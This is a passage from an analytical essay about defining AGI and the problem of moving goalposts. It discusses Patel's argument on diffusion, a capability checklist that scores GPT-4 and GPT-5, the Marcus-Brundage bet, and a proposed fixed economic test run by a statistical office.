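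Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for missing abilities. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, and adds that AI workers should be even easier to take on. They could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers risk choosing badly when they hire a stranger, but they could copy an AI that had already done the job well. This is a strong reply to the idea that firms are merely slow to notice useful workers. It is weaker where the law is the obstacle, since a skilled immigrant doctor may also have to wait for a licence.

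One objection to Patel's approach is that it makes his position unfalsifiable. If he can call every test that AI passes incomplete, no test result could persuade him that AGI had arrived. He expects to move the goalposts again. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on learning from experience and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he will be saying AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z".

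The objection is only partly right. AI that automated 95% of knowledge-work jobs would meet Patel's standard, regardless of its benchmark scores. But nobody can refute his account of what AI lacks as long as he can add to it later. In 2025 he thought the main missing ability was learning on the job. If AI gained that ability and still replaced few workers, he could say it lacked some other ability.

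The Substack writer gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, uses the term "false summit" for an ability that people considered sufficient for intelligence until a machine had it. It is hard to tell an honest discovery of a false summit from an excuse for moving the goalposts. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged revisions to theories by whether they predict anything new or only explain away the last failure. Patel's revision does make predictions, and he would be wrong if AI companies were earning trillions by 2030, or still less than $100 billion. The revision would be more convincing if he also named the next missing ability before AI gained the current one.

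### Fixed checklists

A capability definition can avoid arguments about revenue by listing abilities in advance. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They proposed this definition partly because they thought AGI had become a constantly moving goalpost.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental test results tend to go together. The list has ten broad abilities, each of which counts for 10% of the score, and a system needs 100% to be AGI. The tasks are often simple for people, such as remembering the gist of a story or spotting what is missing from a picture.

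| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
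| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If storing long-term memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%. But a system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%, whatever the weights, so they affect how close it appears to be to AGI but not whether it qualifies.

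The threshold is fixed, but other parts of the definition can change. Hendrycks and colleagues specify abilities and example tasks rather than a set list of questions. Anyone may run the assessment, and testers may add the best evaluations available at the time. This keeps developers from training for one known test, but testers in different years could use different questions and reach different scores.

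The wording of a definition also needs interpretation. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, described in the framework as the ability to keep learning new information. A later system might write notes to itself and consult them the next day. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system keeps memories in a scratchpad or in the model itself. A stricter judge might not count the notes as memory, because a person who has to look everything up in a notebook has a memory problem.

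The method uses tests designed for people, which may not measure the same thing in a machine. GPT-4 scored above 100, the human average, on an IQ test in 2023, but few people thought it had an average person's general intelligence. Chollet made a similar argument about chess. Measuring ten abilities instead of giving one IQ score reduces the problem, because a strong result in mathematics cannot hide a weak memory, but developers could still train a model for each kind of task.

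Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude specialised economic skills and physical abilities, and say that their score does not directly predict automation. A well-educated adult cannot audit a bank without further training, so a system with a score of 100% might not be able to either.

Even when a checklist is fixed, people can switch to another one. Marcus co-wrote the paper, but in response to Huang he cited a different list of ten difficult tasks, which he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The list already existed, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra, but anyone who endorses two standards can choose between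 them after seeing how a system performs.

In a cognitive taxonomy published in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with the measured results of a sample of adults, which is more precise than comparing it with an imagined well-educated person. Keeping the tasks unpublished would make them harder to train for, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a replacement task was as difficult as the original.

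Comparing an AI system with a sample of adults produces a percentage for each cognitive faculty, so somebody still has to decide which combination of percentages counts as AGI. The definition also has to specify when the adults were tested. Suppose a system outperforms 60% of adults tested in 2026. If better schooling raises people's results by 2036, the same system might outperform only 45% of a new sample.

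### What would hold a standard still

A stable standard needs a set of tasks fixed at a stated date, a named judge, and a published rule for deciding both success and failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition comes close, because it compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025 and names a panel to vote. The bet between Marcus and Brundage on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 has a fixed list of tasks, a pass mark, and a date after which one of them must concede.

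An impact-based standard could combine these features. Suppose a national statistical office draws up 1,000 office tasks in January 2027, weighted by what employers paid for them in 2026. It publishes half and keeps the rest secret. An AI system qualifies if professionals appointed by the office accept its work on secret tasks that make up 90% of the wages. The system must also cost no more than a professional and need no more supervision than a new employee. The office tests the leading systems every year until 2032 and publishes every result. If none has passed by then, forecasts of AGI by 2032 on this standard were wrong.

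The test also needs a rule for deciding when it has failed. The office could announce at the start that it will judge the test a poor guide to economic impact if, five years after a system passes, firms still give AI less than a fifth of the work in the basket. Patel could then cite a published rule when arguing that the old test was incomplete, and Kapoor and Narayanan could object to the five-year limit before anyone knew the result.

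The basket would become outdated, as the farm machinery example shows, so the office would need to issue a new one every few years and keep scoring systems on the old ones. A system that scored 95% on the 2026 basket and 60% on the 2031 basket would have met the original standard, but 40% of the work in the newer basket would still need people.
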